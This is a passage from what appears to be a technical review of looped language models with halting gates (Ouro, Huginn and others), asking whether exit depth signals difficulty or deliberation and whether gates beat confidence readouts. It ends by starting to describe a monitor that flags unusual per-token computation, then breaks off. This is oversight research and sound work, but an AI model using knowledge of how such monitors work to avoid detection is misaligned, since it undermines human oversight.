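The passage begins with a comma, so the right column includes only four of the five. Taken together, punctuation marks get more loops than average when the model reads them and fewer when it predicts them. The same passage therefore supports both claims about punctuation, depending on whether each depth is assigned to the token being read or the token being predicted. The numbers are small, but the difference for "of" is large and consistent. The model ran four loops on all five instances and no more than three on the token before each.

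How these models are trained also supports this explanation. In Ouro's objective, a token's exit probabilities weight only the losses of its own prediction. The objective doesn't reward the gate for using more loops at a comma when that would help the model several words later, and global enforcement doesn't change this. The gate's depths should therefore reflect the next token almost entirely.

Still, a token can need depth because later text depends on it. When Mishra and colleagues let prompt tokens exit early in the larger Ouro base model, the text it generated broke down. Running all four loops on just the first two prompt tokens largely restored the model's performance. Errors in the first tokens spread through attention to all later tokens, and nothing in the gate's training would have led it to give those first tokens more loops.

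Part of the disagreement over spaces arises because the two models read different units of text. Graves's network read single characters, so the character after a space was usually the first letter of a new word, which is hard to predict. In Ouro, a word's token normally includes the space before it, and a space is a separate token in the printed passage only before a number, such as "10", "22" or "300". The model then has to predict a digit that the earlier text barely constrains, and more loops would hardly help. The early exits at these spaces are more like the low ponder time at Graves's ID numbers than a counterexample to his pauses between words.

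The unit also matters at commas, because a model that reads whole words must predict the next word immediately after a comma, while one that reads characters first has to predict an easy space. This explains why Mishra and colleagues' model runs four loops at most commas, but not why Graves's network used extra computation there. That computation more likely helped with later predictions, which ACT, unlike Ouro's objective, rewards.

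Results from a character-level transformer complicate this account. Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers*, placed a small router between the layers of a six-layer model. Each router computes a halting probability $p$ for each token and multiplies the next layer's update by $1-p$, so computation varies by layer as well as by token. In a passage from Shakespeare, the first two routers let most updates through. The last two weakened updates at spaces, punctuation and common characters, but preserved them for letters in the middle of words.

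Neither explanation predicts that the model would give spaces less computation. Graves's network also reads characters, but it gives spaces more. And if depth followed the difficulty of predicting the next character, spaces should get more computation than letters in the middle of a word, because the first letter of a word is usually harder to predict than the letters that follow.

One possible reason is that difficulty and removable loss differ here as well. After a space, dozens of words may be plausible, and further layers may do little to narrow them down. In the middle of a word, the letters so far and the context suggest one completion, which later layers may help to find. The difference in design may also contribute. A recurrent network has to fit everything it will need later into one state, so the end of a clause is a good time to reorganise it, whereas a transformer can look up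 earlier tokens through attention. Nobody has tested either idea by running both designs on the same text.

Mohammed's result is also weaker evidence than the numbers from the other studies, because it comes from a coloured plot of a single passage, with no averages by type of character. Mohammed reports that the routers skip about 20% of the computation even without a penalty for using layers, and concludes that they learn to do so from the ordinary training loss. But the routers started with a halting probability of about 0.27, which already amounts to skipping about 22%, and the average halting probability barely changed in training on Shakespeare. It rose to about 0.66 when the task was only to copy a sequence, so the routers can learn how much to skip. The plot is the only evidence about which characters they skip.

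### Words of the same kind

Routing can depend on a word's type without depending on its difficulty. In *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (Cowsik, He and Gromov, 2025), tokens can pass through a collection of modules in any order, and a router selects the next module at each step. Some modules do nothing, so routing a token to them can reduce the computation it receives. After training on web text, different routes handled different kinds of tokens, such as forms of the verb "to be", full stops, and adjectives.

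Part of speech is easy to read from a token's state, and a router may use it because modules work better when they specialise. Cowsik and colleagues interpret the full-stop route as one where attention gathers information about the whole sentence. That would fit Graves's suggestion that boundaries are useful for preparing for what comes next, but it has little to do with whether a full stop is hard to process. If one kind of word regularly takes a longer route because of its part of speech, an observer could wrongly conclude that those words are harder to process.

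Averages over whole texts have the same weakness. Comparing the same kinds of token across subjects would help show whether Huginn uses more loops on moral scenarios because the questions are harder or just because the mix of words and symbols is different. An average can also fail to reflect difficulty at all, as when ANIRA's depth stayed nearly constant while word problems got harder.

In *LoopCD*, Yu, So and Park (2026) used the logit lens to follow Huginn's predictions for individual tokens through all 32 loops in its written solutions to school mathematics problems. For most tokens, the lead of the most likely candidate over the runner-up grew steadily. For about 10 to 15%, which they call hard tokens, the model became confident early and later partly or wholly revised its prediction. Numbers, arithmetic operators, punctuation and words that open a new step, such as "So", were among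 the most frequent hard tokens.

That list seems to show that computation is most unsettled where the arithmetic happens, but these tokens are frequent in any mathematical solution. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues altered the model's predictions only at selected kinds of token, and the shares they report for each kind allow a comparison:

| Kind of token | Share of all tokens | Share of that kind that is hard |
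|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 29.1% | 10.0% |
| Operators | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Everything else | 63.0% | 11.3% |

Numbers and operators were slightly less likely to be hard than other tokens. They appear on the list because they are so common, and knowing that a token is a number barely helps tell whether the model will revise its prediction.

Hard tokens mattered more to the solution than easy ones. When Yu and colleagues replaced hard tokens in correct solutions, 52.9% of the solutions became incorrect, compared with 31.3% when they replaced easy ones. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several reasoning steps, the figures were 71.9% and 25.9%.

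Huginn ran all 32 loops on every token in this analysis, so a hard token here is one whose prediction was unstable, not one that was given more loops. A hard token could even get few loops under a rule that stops when the prediction settles, because the rule could exit during the early confidence and miss the later revision. In practice, this seems to do little harm. When Yu and colleagues let Huginn stop once its hidden states had nearly stopped changing, it solved 33.7% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 33.2% at full depth.

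## Does extra depth mean that the model is deliberating?

Huginn did about as well when it could stop early, so many of its loops added nothing to the answer. A model deliberates over a token if its later loops work out the answer from intermediate results computed in earlier loops. Deliberation in this sense does not imply awareness. Extra loops can also be spent on sharpening or repetition. In sharpening, the answer is already present after the first loop, and later loops only make it more probable. In repetition, the state has settled and no longer changes.

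The table gives invented readings of a model's state for the sum 2 × 3 + 1.

| After loop | Deliberation | Sharpening | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, the product | 7, with a probability of 0.40 | 7, with a probability of 0.95 |
| 2 | 7, with a probability of 0.60 | 7, with a probability of 0.70 | 7, with a probability of 0.95 |
| 3 | 7, with a probability of 0.95 | 7, with a probability of 0.95 | 7, with a probability of 0.95 |

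An observer who knows only that the token exited after three loops can't tell which column applies. Three tests can help. The first decodes the state after each loop, with a probe or the logit lens, to check whether the 6 appears before the 7. Later loops might not use a readable 6, so the second test, activation patching, replaces the state with one from another run, such as 2 × 4 + 1, and checks whether the answer changes to 9. The third forces the model to exit after loop one. If it already outputs 7, the later loops weren't needed to find the answer. Otherwise they were needed, but they may only have moved 7 up from second place.

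### Hops along a chain

The clearest evidence for deliberation comes from a task in which every intermediate result is known. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small looped transformers to follow links around a ring of 16 nodes. The prompt lists the links in shuffled order, then gives a starting node and a number of hops. If the links include 3→11, 11→6, 6→2 and 2→9, four hops from node 3 lead to node 9. Training did not require the model to represent nodes 11, 6 and 2 along the way.

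Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes to read each node on the route from the state just before the answer. They counted a node as readable if the probe's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points above that of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. In most runs, the nodes became readable in the order of the route, but the number of loops this took depended on the model's shape:

| Layers in the block | Loops | Progress on an eight-hop route |
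|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | About one hop per loop, finished by loop 12 |
| 4 | 8 | About two loops for the first hop, later two hops in one loop, finished by loop 8 |
| 8 | 4 | Several hops per loop, finished in loop 4 |

The first row describes two of three training runs. In those two, no further nodes became readable once the route was finished, and the last few loops look like repetition. In the third, the answer became readable by loop 10 but the nodes for hops two to seven never did, so a model can reach the right answer without intermediate results that a linear probe can find. These models have no halting gate and always run every loop.

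When Sesodia and colleagues forced one run of the eight-loop model to exit after a given number of loops and applied its output layer, it tended to output the node that many hops along the route. The probability of that node rose from 0.53 after loop four to 1.00 after loop seven. Stopping early therefore produced the correct answer to a shorter question, which neither sharpening nor repetition would explain. But the output followed every hop in only one run of each model shape.

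For the patching test, they copied in the state from a second prompt with the same ring but a different starting node. In two of three runs, the model always gave the second prompt's answer on six-hop routes if they copied the state after loop two or later. In the third run, the copy had to come after loop six. So the later loops continue from the state they receive. But the copied state may still contain the second prompt's starting node, in which case the later loops could compute the whole route from there.

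A stricter version of the test copies a state from a prompt with the same starting node but a different ring. If the state holds only the current node, the model should continue from that node and make the remaining hops on the new prompt's ring. It did so in one of five runs of the eight-loop model and in no run of the 16-loop model. The failures don't prove that the current node goes unused, because the state may also hold something specific to the old ring, such as where a link appears in the prompt. Still, the evidence that these models use their intermediate results is weaker than the evidence that they compute them.

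An ordinary 32-layer transformer also solved the task in four of five runs, at a lower learning rate. On four-hop routes, no node beyond the start was readable in the first 25 layers, and then all four became readable between layers 26 and 30. The ordinary model and the eight-loop model apply the same number of layers and reach the same answers, so we can't tell from their depth that the eight-loop model makes readable progress throughout and the ordinary model only near the end.

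### Answers that arrive later for longer chains

In the ring task, the prompt contains all the links. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* instead tested whether models can combine facts stored in their weights. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to retrieve John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. The training data used invented entities and relations with the same structure.

In a model with two loops, the logit lens found the intermediate entity at the first relation and the answer at the second. This pattern emerged only partway through training. Before that, the model answered its training questions correctly, but the lens could not reliably find the intermediate entity, which suggests that the model had memorised the answers. The model ran two loops in both stages, so the loop count was the same whether it recalled an answer or composed one.

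The correct answer first appeared at a later loop on longer chains. Lam-Muir (2026), in *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, retrained the 30-million-parameter model from that study and measured this timing on 340 questions. The median was loop 1 for chains of one or two hops, loop 2 for three to five, loop 3 for six to eight, and loop 4 for nine or ten.

This timing alone doesn't rule out sharpening, since the original study found that these models are less confident on longer chains even at their best. But Lam-Muir found that the correct answer took the lead suddenly, whereas sharpening would normally raise its score more gradually. On chains of three to ten hops, the correct answer's score rose relative to its strongest competitor's by a median of 6.4 to 9.6 logits in a single loop. Logits are the raw scores that the output layer turns into probabilities, and a rise of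 6.4 multiplies the odds between two tokens by about 600.

However, the intermediate entities did not appear in the predictions at any loop. Lam-Muir looked for them only through the output layer, so the model may have stored them in a form that this layer can't decode. Alternatively, it may have composed the facts without representing each entity separately.

The study is a preprint by a single author at a company, and AI models did much of the analysis, drafting and coding. In its favour, Lam-Muir set the criteria before collecting the data and reports which ones the results failed to meet. But the retrained model used the same settings and random seed as the original, so their agreement is weak evidence about other seeds. The retrained model also ran a fixed number of loops, and Lam-Muir did not test what happens when it has to answer just before the correct answer appears.

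### Digits in order

*Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition* (Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee, 2026) studies a one-layer looped transformer with a working PonderNet halting gate on every token. The model adds two numbers written lowest digit first, so 23 + 18 = 41 becomes 32+81=14. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, it added numbers of up to 34 digits with over 99% accuracy.

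The number of loops grew roughly in line with the length of the answer and reached several dozen. The depth prior averaged only four loops, so the gate departed far from it when the task required more computation. As a control, Ibrahimli and colleagues trained one model that always ran 40 loops. It learned the training lengths but did much worse on longer numbers. The gate's choices may not explain this result, because PonderNet's objective also trains the prediction at every loop.

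For each digit of the answer, the state changed most within a narrow range of loops. In that range, a probe could read the digit's position, and the correct digit became likely in the output. The range came later for each successive digit, and the stopping probability rose only after the correct digit had become likely. In this model, a late exit is therefore good evidence that the answer became available late. But if a token exits after 40 loops, not all 40 were necessarily useful, since its state changes mainly within that narrow range.

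The model writes its answer one digit at a time and can read what it has already written, so it can work out each carry from the previous column without going through the whole number again. Suppose the digits in that column were 7 and 2. If the model wrote 0 for their sum, a carry came in and another goes out, and if it wrote 9, there was no carry. The loops therefore need not be passing a carry from digit to digit.

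Finding the right column may be harder than adding the digits. The model has no positional encoding, the signal that usually marks each token's place in the text, so the long exits could reflect keeping track of the column more than adding. That would still be a stepwise computation, but probably not the one an observer would assume. Ibrahimli and colleagues describe probes for carries but report no results from them. They also didn't alter the model's states, so their evidence is correlational, like the regression on ANIRA's graph searches.

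### Huginn and small sums

These tasks all have a fixed procedure that the model practised thousands of times. Huginn learned from general text, code and mathematics. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, prompted it to give only the final answer to questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?" and looked for hidden intermediate results.

Huginn answered 19% of the 2,000 questions correctly. From those it got right, Lu and colleagues selected 67 whose intermediate and final results were different single digits, which are easy to follow as tokens. They ran 16 loops and tracked how highly each result ranked among all possible tokens, using both the logit lens and a second method that first passed the state through Huginn's own closing layers. Both results rose quickly in the early loops, with the final result ahead, whereas deliberation should have raised the intermediate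 result first and the final one later. In most examples the two swapped places at around loop six. Lu and colleagues suggest that this could be a re-evaluation of the answer, but they did not test this.

The selected questions may have been poorly suited to revealing intermediate results. A model that gets four in five of these questions wrong may have recalled or guessed many of the answers it got right, and neither requires an intermediate result. Sesodia and colleagues add that Lu and colleagues trained no probes, and report that the logit lens missed intermediate nodes in most of their own models too. They also point to Huginn's training, in which the number of loops varied at random and gradients reached only the last eight. Lu and colleagues don't rule out hidden reasoning that their tools could not detect. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) is more positive and reports that Huginn's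 hidden states encode reward signals, although a state could carry information about the quality of an answer without any stepwise computation.

A comparison with written reasoning gives stronger evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Lu and colleagues again asked Huginn for only the answer. Accuracy rose from 3.11% with four loops to 4.93% with 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. When Huginn wrote out its steps, its accuracy was 24.87% under strict scoring and 38.13% under flexible scoring. Any useful stepwise work Huginn does on such problems therefore happens mostly across the tokens it writes, rather than across the loops within a token.

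### The same pattern without a gate

An ordinary transformer is a good control because it has no halting mechanism, but the logit lens can still show at which layer the answer first appears. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to short family stories. For example, if Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth, the model should predict that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. They generated 100 stories for each chain length from two to ten relations.

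In most of the smaller pretrained models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for every chain length. In some larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains. Curth and colleagues call this evidence limited. They also cite two 2025 studies, by Csordás and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues, that found no such effect. They suggest that looser measures of difficulty and averaging over many tokens may have hidden it in those studies.

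The effect became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories and updated all their weights. It was absent from the logit lens results when they used LoRA, a lighter method that here trained only small additions to the attention weights. Both methods produced models that solved chains of up to ten relations. On chains of 11 to 15, the LoRA models remained accurate, while the fully trained models, whose answers appeared later on harder stories, got worse.

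A confidence-based early-exit rule would probably make some of these ordinary models exit later on longer stories. Exit depth can therefore increase with difficulty without a learned gate or loops, so a halting model that shows this pattern isn't necessarily doing anything that an ordinary transformer doesn't.

Patching also showed that part of the computation happens before the answer token. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, then copied single states from the original version into the changed one to see which restored the original prediction. In the models trained on the task, states at later relations in the story could partly restore it. These models had begun to combine relations before they reached the question, so the depth at the answer token does not include that earlier computation. ANIRA similarly seems to evaluate parts of an arithmetic expression while reading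 it.

### Loops that undo a right answer

If extra loops always continued reasoning towards the answer, they should seldom replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. In *Think-at-Hard*, Fu, You and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They converted the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to Ouro's design with two loops, then compared the model's most likely next token after each loop with the actual next token in the text.

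| | Right after loop two | Wrong after loop two |
|---|---|---|
| Right after loop one | 71.0% | 2.1% |
| Wrong after loop one | 8.7% | 18.2% |

The second loop raised accuracy from 73.1% to 79.7%. For 89.2% of tokens, it did not change whether the prediction was correct, and about a fifth of the rest went from right to wrong. Some of the errors are probably harmless, since a text can often continue with more than one word.

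An oracle that runs the second loop only when the first prediction is wrong would reach 81.8%. The oracle also helped when the model wrote its own answers. For that test, Fu and colleagues used a larger model's predictions in place of the correct tokens. On problems from the AMC mathematics competition, the score rose from 40.6% with two loops on every token to 47.9% with the oracle. This gain overstates what a gate could achieve alone, because the oracle draws on the larger model's knowledge.

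Fu and colleagues then built a model, also called Think-at-Hard, with a learned decider that gives only about 7% of tokens a second loop. It most often chose tokens such as "But" and "So", which can change the direction of an argument. The decider was trained to identify tokens that an ordinary fine-tuned model would mispredict, which is a simpler target than deliberation, although its choices look like deliberation at turning points. The model averaged 51.3% on nine benchmarks, compared with 47.5% for an ordinary model trained on the same data. With the second loop switched off, it still scored 49.6%, so more than half of the improvement came from better predictions in the first pass rather than the extra computation.

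Long runs can do similar damage. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, the correct answer's lead over its strongest competitor peaked and then shrank as the loops continued, at every chain length. The peak was lower for longer chains, so the correct answer had less of a lead to lose. The lead shrank much more slowly in models trained with a varying number of loops. Ordinary transformers can lose a correct answer too. Phi-4-Reasoning got up to 50% of the ten-relation family stories right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where it often predicted a blank. Curth and colleagues think the prompt format may be partly responsible.

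*Loop, Think, & Generalize* found that Huginn's rule of stopping as soon as the prediction seems settled often acted too early on chains of facts, while the entropy was still high. Requiring low entropy as well gave better answers and loop counts that followed the number of hops more closely.

### Inferring deliberation from exit depth

Suppose one token exits after four loops and its neighbours exit after two. If a confidence rule determined the exit, the token's prediction was not confident enough by loop three. If a trained gate determined it, the gate's output favoured continuing after loop three, and how informative that is depends on how the gate was trained. Neither inference identifies an intermediate result, and the extra loops may even have made the prediction worse.

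An early exit isn't good evidence against deliberation either. An eight-layer block covered several hops in one loop on the ring task, and a single loop of Ouro has 24 or 48 layers. The model could therefore finish a chain of reasoning within its first loop, or do much of the reasoning at earlier tokens. Exit depth limits how many layers can run in sequence at a token before the model makes its prediction, but a higher limit doesn't show that the model used the extra layers for successive reasoning steps.

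A claim of deliberation needs evidence that an intermediate result exists and that changing it changes the answer in the expected way. Such evidence is feasible to get for rings and sums, but, as Sesodia and colleagues point out, the correct values of intermediate states are not known for natural text. Exit depth is more useful there for deciding which tokens to examine. Tokens that exit late and would have received a different prediction at an earlier loop are a sensible place to start, because repetition cannot explain them.

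## Does the halting signal say more than the model's confidence does?

An observer can already choose which tokens to examine using the entropy of the prediction and the top-1 probability (the probability of the most likely token). In a looped model, the observer can also use how much the prediction or hidden state changes from one loop to the next. A halting gate is useful for this purpose only if it adds information to these measures. Suppose two tokens match on all of them after loop two, but the gate gives one a stopping probability of 0.2 and the other 0.7. The gate adds information here if the first token gains more from a third loop than the second does.

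It could. Ouro's gate and its output layer read the same state $h_t$:

$$\lambda_t = \sigma(w^\top h_t + b), \qquad p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Entropy reduces the prediction $p_t$ to one number, while the gate reads a state of 2,048 numbers, so the gate could respond to a great deal that entropy leaves out. But the gate reads only the current state, while a measure of change also uses the previous one and can capture information that the gate cannot.

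### A gate that shapes what it reads

Popescu and colleagues separate a halting gate's effect on the trajectory, the sequence of states a token passes through, from its effect on the readout, the rule that picks an exit from that sequence. When a gate trains jointly with the model, as in PonderNet and Ouro's first stage, its exit probabilities shape the trajectory by weighting the loss at each loop during training, and later they select the exit. If a jointly trained model performs badly, the gate may be stopping at the wrong loop, or the trajectory may contain no good state to stop at.

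To separate the two, Popescu and colleagues replaced the gate's loss weights with constants that are the same for every input. In this fixed-prior training, the model learns no stopping rule. With six loops, a uniform prior gives each loop a weight of one sixth. A geometric prior with a parameter of 0.3 gives weights of 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17, where the last loop gets the remainder. A simple readout, which had no influence on the states, then chooses the exits.

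They trained small models on MANO expressions with up to ten operations and tested two kinds of readout. Confidence readouts stop when the entropy is low, the top-1 probability is high, or the margin between the two highest logits is large. Convergence readouts stop when the prediction, logits or hidden state barely changes between loops. The table gives the lowest average number of loops at which each combination reached a given accuracy, averaged over three training runs. A dash means no run reached that accuracy.

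| Training | Stopping rule | 95% | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed uniform prior | Same depth for all | 4.50 | 6.00 | – |
| Fixed uniform prior | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 | – |
| Joint, uniform prior | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | – |
| Joint, uniform prior | MLP gate | 4.30 | – | – |
| Fixed geometric prior | Same depth for all | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Fixed geometric prior | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
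| Joint, geometric prior | Linear gate | 2.80 | – | – |
| Joint, geometric prior | MLP gate | 3.58 | – | – |

The margin readout needed at most about half as many loops as the gates, even though Popescu and colleagues chose the best depth-prior strength for each kind of gate. The gap was smaller on binary parity, which nearly every method solved. With a uniform prior, a top-1 readout and a linear gate both reached 99.6%, using 1.30 and 1.77 loops respectively.

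Even without adaptive stopping, the fixed-prior model (the first row for the geometric prior) reached 95% at 2.50 loops, ahead of both learned gates. Much of the gates' deficit must therefore come from the states that training produced, so the table is a better comparison of training methods than of stopping signals.

### Testing the states and the gate separately

Popescu and colleagues forced models to exit after each loop in turn. Fixed-prior models gave useful predictions in the early loops, even on long expressions. Jointly trained models were often less accurate in those loops and improved mainly in later ones. One jointly trained model reached 76.1% accuracy with all six loops and 75.4% when its gate stopped it after an average of 1.59 loops. Its fixed-prior counterpart reached 100% both with all six loops and when the margin readout stopped it after an average of 1.26.

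Popescu and colleagues also froze trained models and fitted new gates to their states. On fixed-prior states, the new gates came close to the last loop's accuracy at a much lower average depth, so even a linear gate can learn a good stopping rule. Simple readouts did about as well. On states from joint training, new gates did no better than the original ones, which again suggests that the problem lies in the trajectory of states. The researchers do not regard their results as evidence against learned halting in principle. They object to current training objectives, which use one distribution for both jobs.

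MANO is also an easy case for confidence readouts. Every expression has one answer that the model can calculate, so high entropy usually means the model hasn't finished calculating. MANO has nothing like Graves's random ID numbers, where entropy is high but more computation is useless. Without such cases, a gate has little chance to improve on entropy. In the model with the uniform prior, entropy had a rank correlation of 1.00 with the number of operations, compared with 0.80 for the change in prediction and 0.35 for the movement of the hidden state. The perfect correlation presumably comes from averaging over all expressions of the same length, since individual expressions would overlap. No gate could rank those averages better than entropy does.

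### The comparison on Ouro

The released Ouro models allow a cleaner test of the signal because all the stopping rules use the same states. Popescu and colleagues compared the gate with seven simple readouts on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They chose thresholds on one set of questions and tested them on another. Each cell below gives accuracy and average number of loops, with the best simple readout for that model and benchmark.

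| Benchmark | 1.4B, gate | 1.4B, simple readout | 2.6B, gate | 2.6B, simple readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.6%, 3.75 | 67.3%, 3.86 | 74.4%, 3.33 | 74.7%, 3.30 |
| ARC-Easy | 82.9%, 2.72 | 83.2%, 2.69 | 87.2%, 3.68 | 87.2%, 3.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 59.8%, 2.65 | 59.5%, 3.12 | 66.6%, 3.38 | 65.8%, 2.90 |
| OpenBookQA | 42.8%, 3.13 | 41.6%, 2.95 | 43.4%, 3.78 | 41.6%, 2.63 |
| HellaSwag | 72.8%, 3.94 | 72.9%, 3.13 | 77.5%, 2.93 | 77.6%, 3.69 |
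| CommonsenseQA | 74.7%, 3.43 | 74.9%, 3.93 | 81.1%, 2.49 | 80.5%, 2.37 |

The simple readout was more accurate in five of the twelve pairs, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. The gate used fewer loops without losing accuracy in three pairs. Averaged over all twelve, the gate scored 69.2% with 3.27 loops and the simple readouts scored 68.9% with 3.21. The differences are small and come from single runs, so the two methods appear to perform about equally well.

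The comparison also favors the simple readouts, because the table shows the best of seven for each pair. In eight of the twelve pairs, the best readout measured movement of the hidden state, which had been the weakest guide to difficulty on MANO. Anyone replacing the gate with a single simple readout would first have to find out which one works for the model and task.

Popescu and colleagues repeated the test on Ouro's reasoning versions and listed the best rule for each pair. By their published figures, a simple readout won eight of the twelve pairs and the gate won four, although they write that the simple readouts won seven. If all eight rules were equally good and independent, the gate would win only one or two.

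### Evidence in the gate's favour

Zhu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for the gate on MMLU. They compared the gate, before and after its second stage of training, with a fixed exit and a rule that stops when the hidden state moves less than a set distance. The fully trained gate was the most accurate at every average depth, though the movement rule came within one to two points of the gate at two to three loops.

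The gate's 66% at an average of 2.5 loops can be compared with choosing depths at random. Ouro's smaller model scored 60.4% with two loops and 66.7% with three, so sending a random half of the questions to each would give about 63.6%. The fully trained gate beats that by more than two points, so it must be selecting questions that benefit from more loops. The gate from the first stage barely beats it, at about 64%, so the second stage's labels seem to have supplied much of the useful signal. Zhu and colleagues did not compare the gate with entropy or top-1 probability, so their results cannot show whether it provides information beyond the model's confidence.

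Those tests score answers to multiple-choice questions. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, tested exits for each token of a written solution. They built a system that lets a server process tokens with different numbers of loops together, and measured the smaller Ouro model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Exiting by the gate gave more accurate answers than a fixed depth at every average number of loops, and accuracy declined little as the average fell to about 2.5.

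Part of that lead may come from how the prompt is processed rather than from the exits during generation. Their system runs every prompt token at full depth and allows exits only in the generated text, whereas they describe the fixed-depth alternative as cutting loops for all tokens. Mishra and colleagues found that Ouro is sensitive to missing loops in the prompt. The advantage is also not specific to learned gates, since Huginn has none and stopping it when its hidden state settles also beat fixed depth at every average depth. Schwethelm and colleagues did not test a confidence readout on Ouro.

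### Predicting an exit before it happens

In Schwethelm and colleagues' system, the server has to assemble the next batch of tokens while the current loop is still running, but Ouro's gate produces an exit decision only when the loop ends. They therefore froze Ouro and trained two new gates to imitate the original. The lookahead gate uses the state after one loop to predict whether the token will exit after the next. The pre-loop gate predicts the exit depth before the first loop.

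The lookahead gate had about the same accuracy and the same average depth as the original gate at each threshold. The state after loop two therefore already contains most of what is needed to predict whether the original gate will stop the token after loop three. If an exit can be predicted a loop earlier, it is more like a forecast that further loops will add little than a sign that the model has just found an answer.

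*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Olszowiec et al., 2026) reports similar evidence from eight looped models. In most of them, the top prediction for the large majority of generated tokens was already final after the first loop. Ouro's gate fired several loops after the top prediction had settled. Later loops can still be useful because they can make that prediction more probable, but the exit time is a poor indicator of when the model first reached it.

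The lookahead result is limited evidence. Schwethelm and colleagues required at least two loops, and the fourth is always the last, so the gate had only two decisions to predict for each token. Matching curves don't prove that the two gates stop the same tokens. With an adjusted threshold, Huginn's convergence rule could also make its decision one loop early without losing accuracy. Early predictability may therefore be a property of how these models' states develop, rather than of a particular halting signal.

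The pre-loop gate performed poorly. Ouro has no layers before its loop, so the state there is presumably just the current token's vector, before attention has added anything from the rest of the text. If exit depth depended mainly on the current token, this gate should have done well. Its poor performance suggests that Ouro's own gate responds largely to context. Entropy depends on context too, so this result doesn't show that the gate carries information that entropy lacks.

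### Saving computation and informing an observer

These studies evaluate a gate by how much accuracy the model keeps for a given number of loops. This is the right test for a developer who wants the model to use less computation, but it does not measure how much information the gate adds for an observer who can also read the entropy.

A tie between the gate and an entropy rule, like the one on Ouro, does not show whether the gate adds information to the entropy. Suppose that 20 of 100 tokens would benefit from another loop, and that each rule flags ten of them with no false alarms. The two rules then save the same amount of computation at the same accuracy. If they flag the same ten tokens, the gate adds no information. If they flag no tokens in common, using both rules identifies all 20.

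The questions of whether a gate saves computation and whether it is informative can have opposite answers. A gate that copied the entropy would save computation but add no information. Popescu and colleagues' jointly trained gates assigned longer expressions a higher probability of a late exit, so they carried information about difficulty even in models that needed too many loops to solve the expressions.

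Even the answer about savings depends on how the comparison sets its thresholds. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* compared a probe with the gate on the smaller Ouro model, with one exit decision per multiple-choice question. One rule for choosing thresholds allowed measured accuracy on the development questions to fall by up to one percentage point. A stricter rule also required the upper end of the estimated loss to stay below one point.

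| Rule for choosing thresholds | Loops saved by the probe | Loops saved by the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loss at most one point | 33.7% | 35.9% |
| Upper estimate also at most one point | 23.9% | 18.6% |

The gate beat the probe under the first rule but lost to it under the second, with the same model and test questions. The first row is less reliable, because five of its six combinations of benchmark and method lost more than one point of accuracy on the test questions. In the second row, the probe lost an average of 0.39 points and the gate 0.08, so part of the probe's lead came from using more of the allowed loss.

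### The missing regression

A direct test of the gate's information would predict how much further loops help, once with the gate and once without it. After loop $t$, the loss that Ouro's remaining loops would remove is

$$G_t = \ell_t - \ell_4$$

Let $x_t$ contain the entropy, the top-1 probability, the divergence from the previous loop's prediction and the distance that the hidden state has moved. The test fits two models on some documents and compares their errors on others:

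$$\hat{G}_t = f(x_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{G}_t = g(x_t, \lambda_t)$$

If the second has a clearly lower error, the gate adds information about the value of further loops. The functions $f$ and $g$ have to be flexible because the relation between entropy and removed loss is probably nonlinear. If $f$ were linear, a gate that was only a nonlinear function of entropy could appear to add information.

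The gate's probability $\lambda_t$ is a better input than the exit depth, which takes only four values in Ouro and changes with the exit threshold. Each loop needs its own fit. The first may be the most interesting because there is no change between loops to measure yet, so the gate is compared only with the entropy and top-1 probability. Adding the current token's identity to both models would test whether word type explains the gate's contribution. The data should be easy to collect, since Ouro's released code already computes all four loops and a gate value for every token.

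An observer might want to predict a different target, such as whether the top token will change or whether a probe can find an intermediate result. The gate could add information about only some of these targets, so each one needs its own pair of fits.

No published study appears to have run this regression on individual tokens. The closest is the probe in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, whose inputs include the top-1 probability and entropy over the answer options, the entropy over the whole vocabulary, and the gate's accumulated probability. The probe predicts whether the current answer will stay the same through all later loops. This target differs from removed loss and does not measure whether the answer is right.

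Under the stricter rule, this probe saved 0.1 percentage points more of the loops than a readout that used only the divergence between successive predictions (95% interval −0.4 to +0.7). One untrained number therefore did about as well as a trained combination of confidence, entropy and the gate, which gives some reason to expect that the gate adds little for questions of this kind. But the probe's inputs did not include the divergence, so the comparison is between two different sets of measures. Isolating the gate's effect would require fitting the same probe with and without it.

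The gate did do better on unfamiliar questions. On Social IQa, a benchmark about social situations that wasn't used to fit the probe or choose thresholds, the probe stopped too early on most questions and lost 3.26 points of accuracy, while the gate kept its loss within the one-point limit. The regression would therefore need test documents unlike those used in either fit, since the extra inputs may improve predictions on familiar text but worsen them elsewhere.

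## How far could a monitor rely on per-token computation?

A monitor is software that watches a model in use and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. For a looped model with a halting gate, the monitor would log each token's exit depth on ordinary traffic, learn which depths are normal in which circumstances, and flag departures. A simple score for a token with exit depth $d$ in circumstances $c$ is

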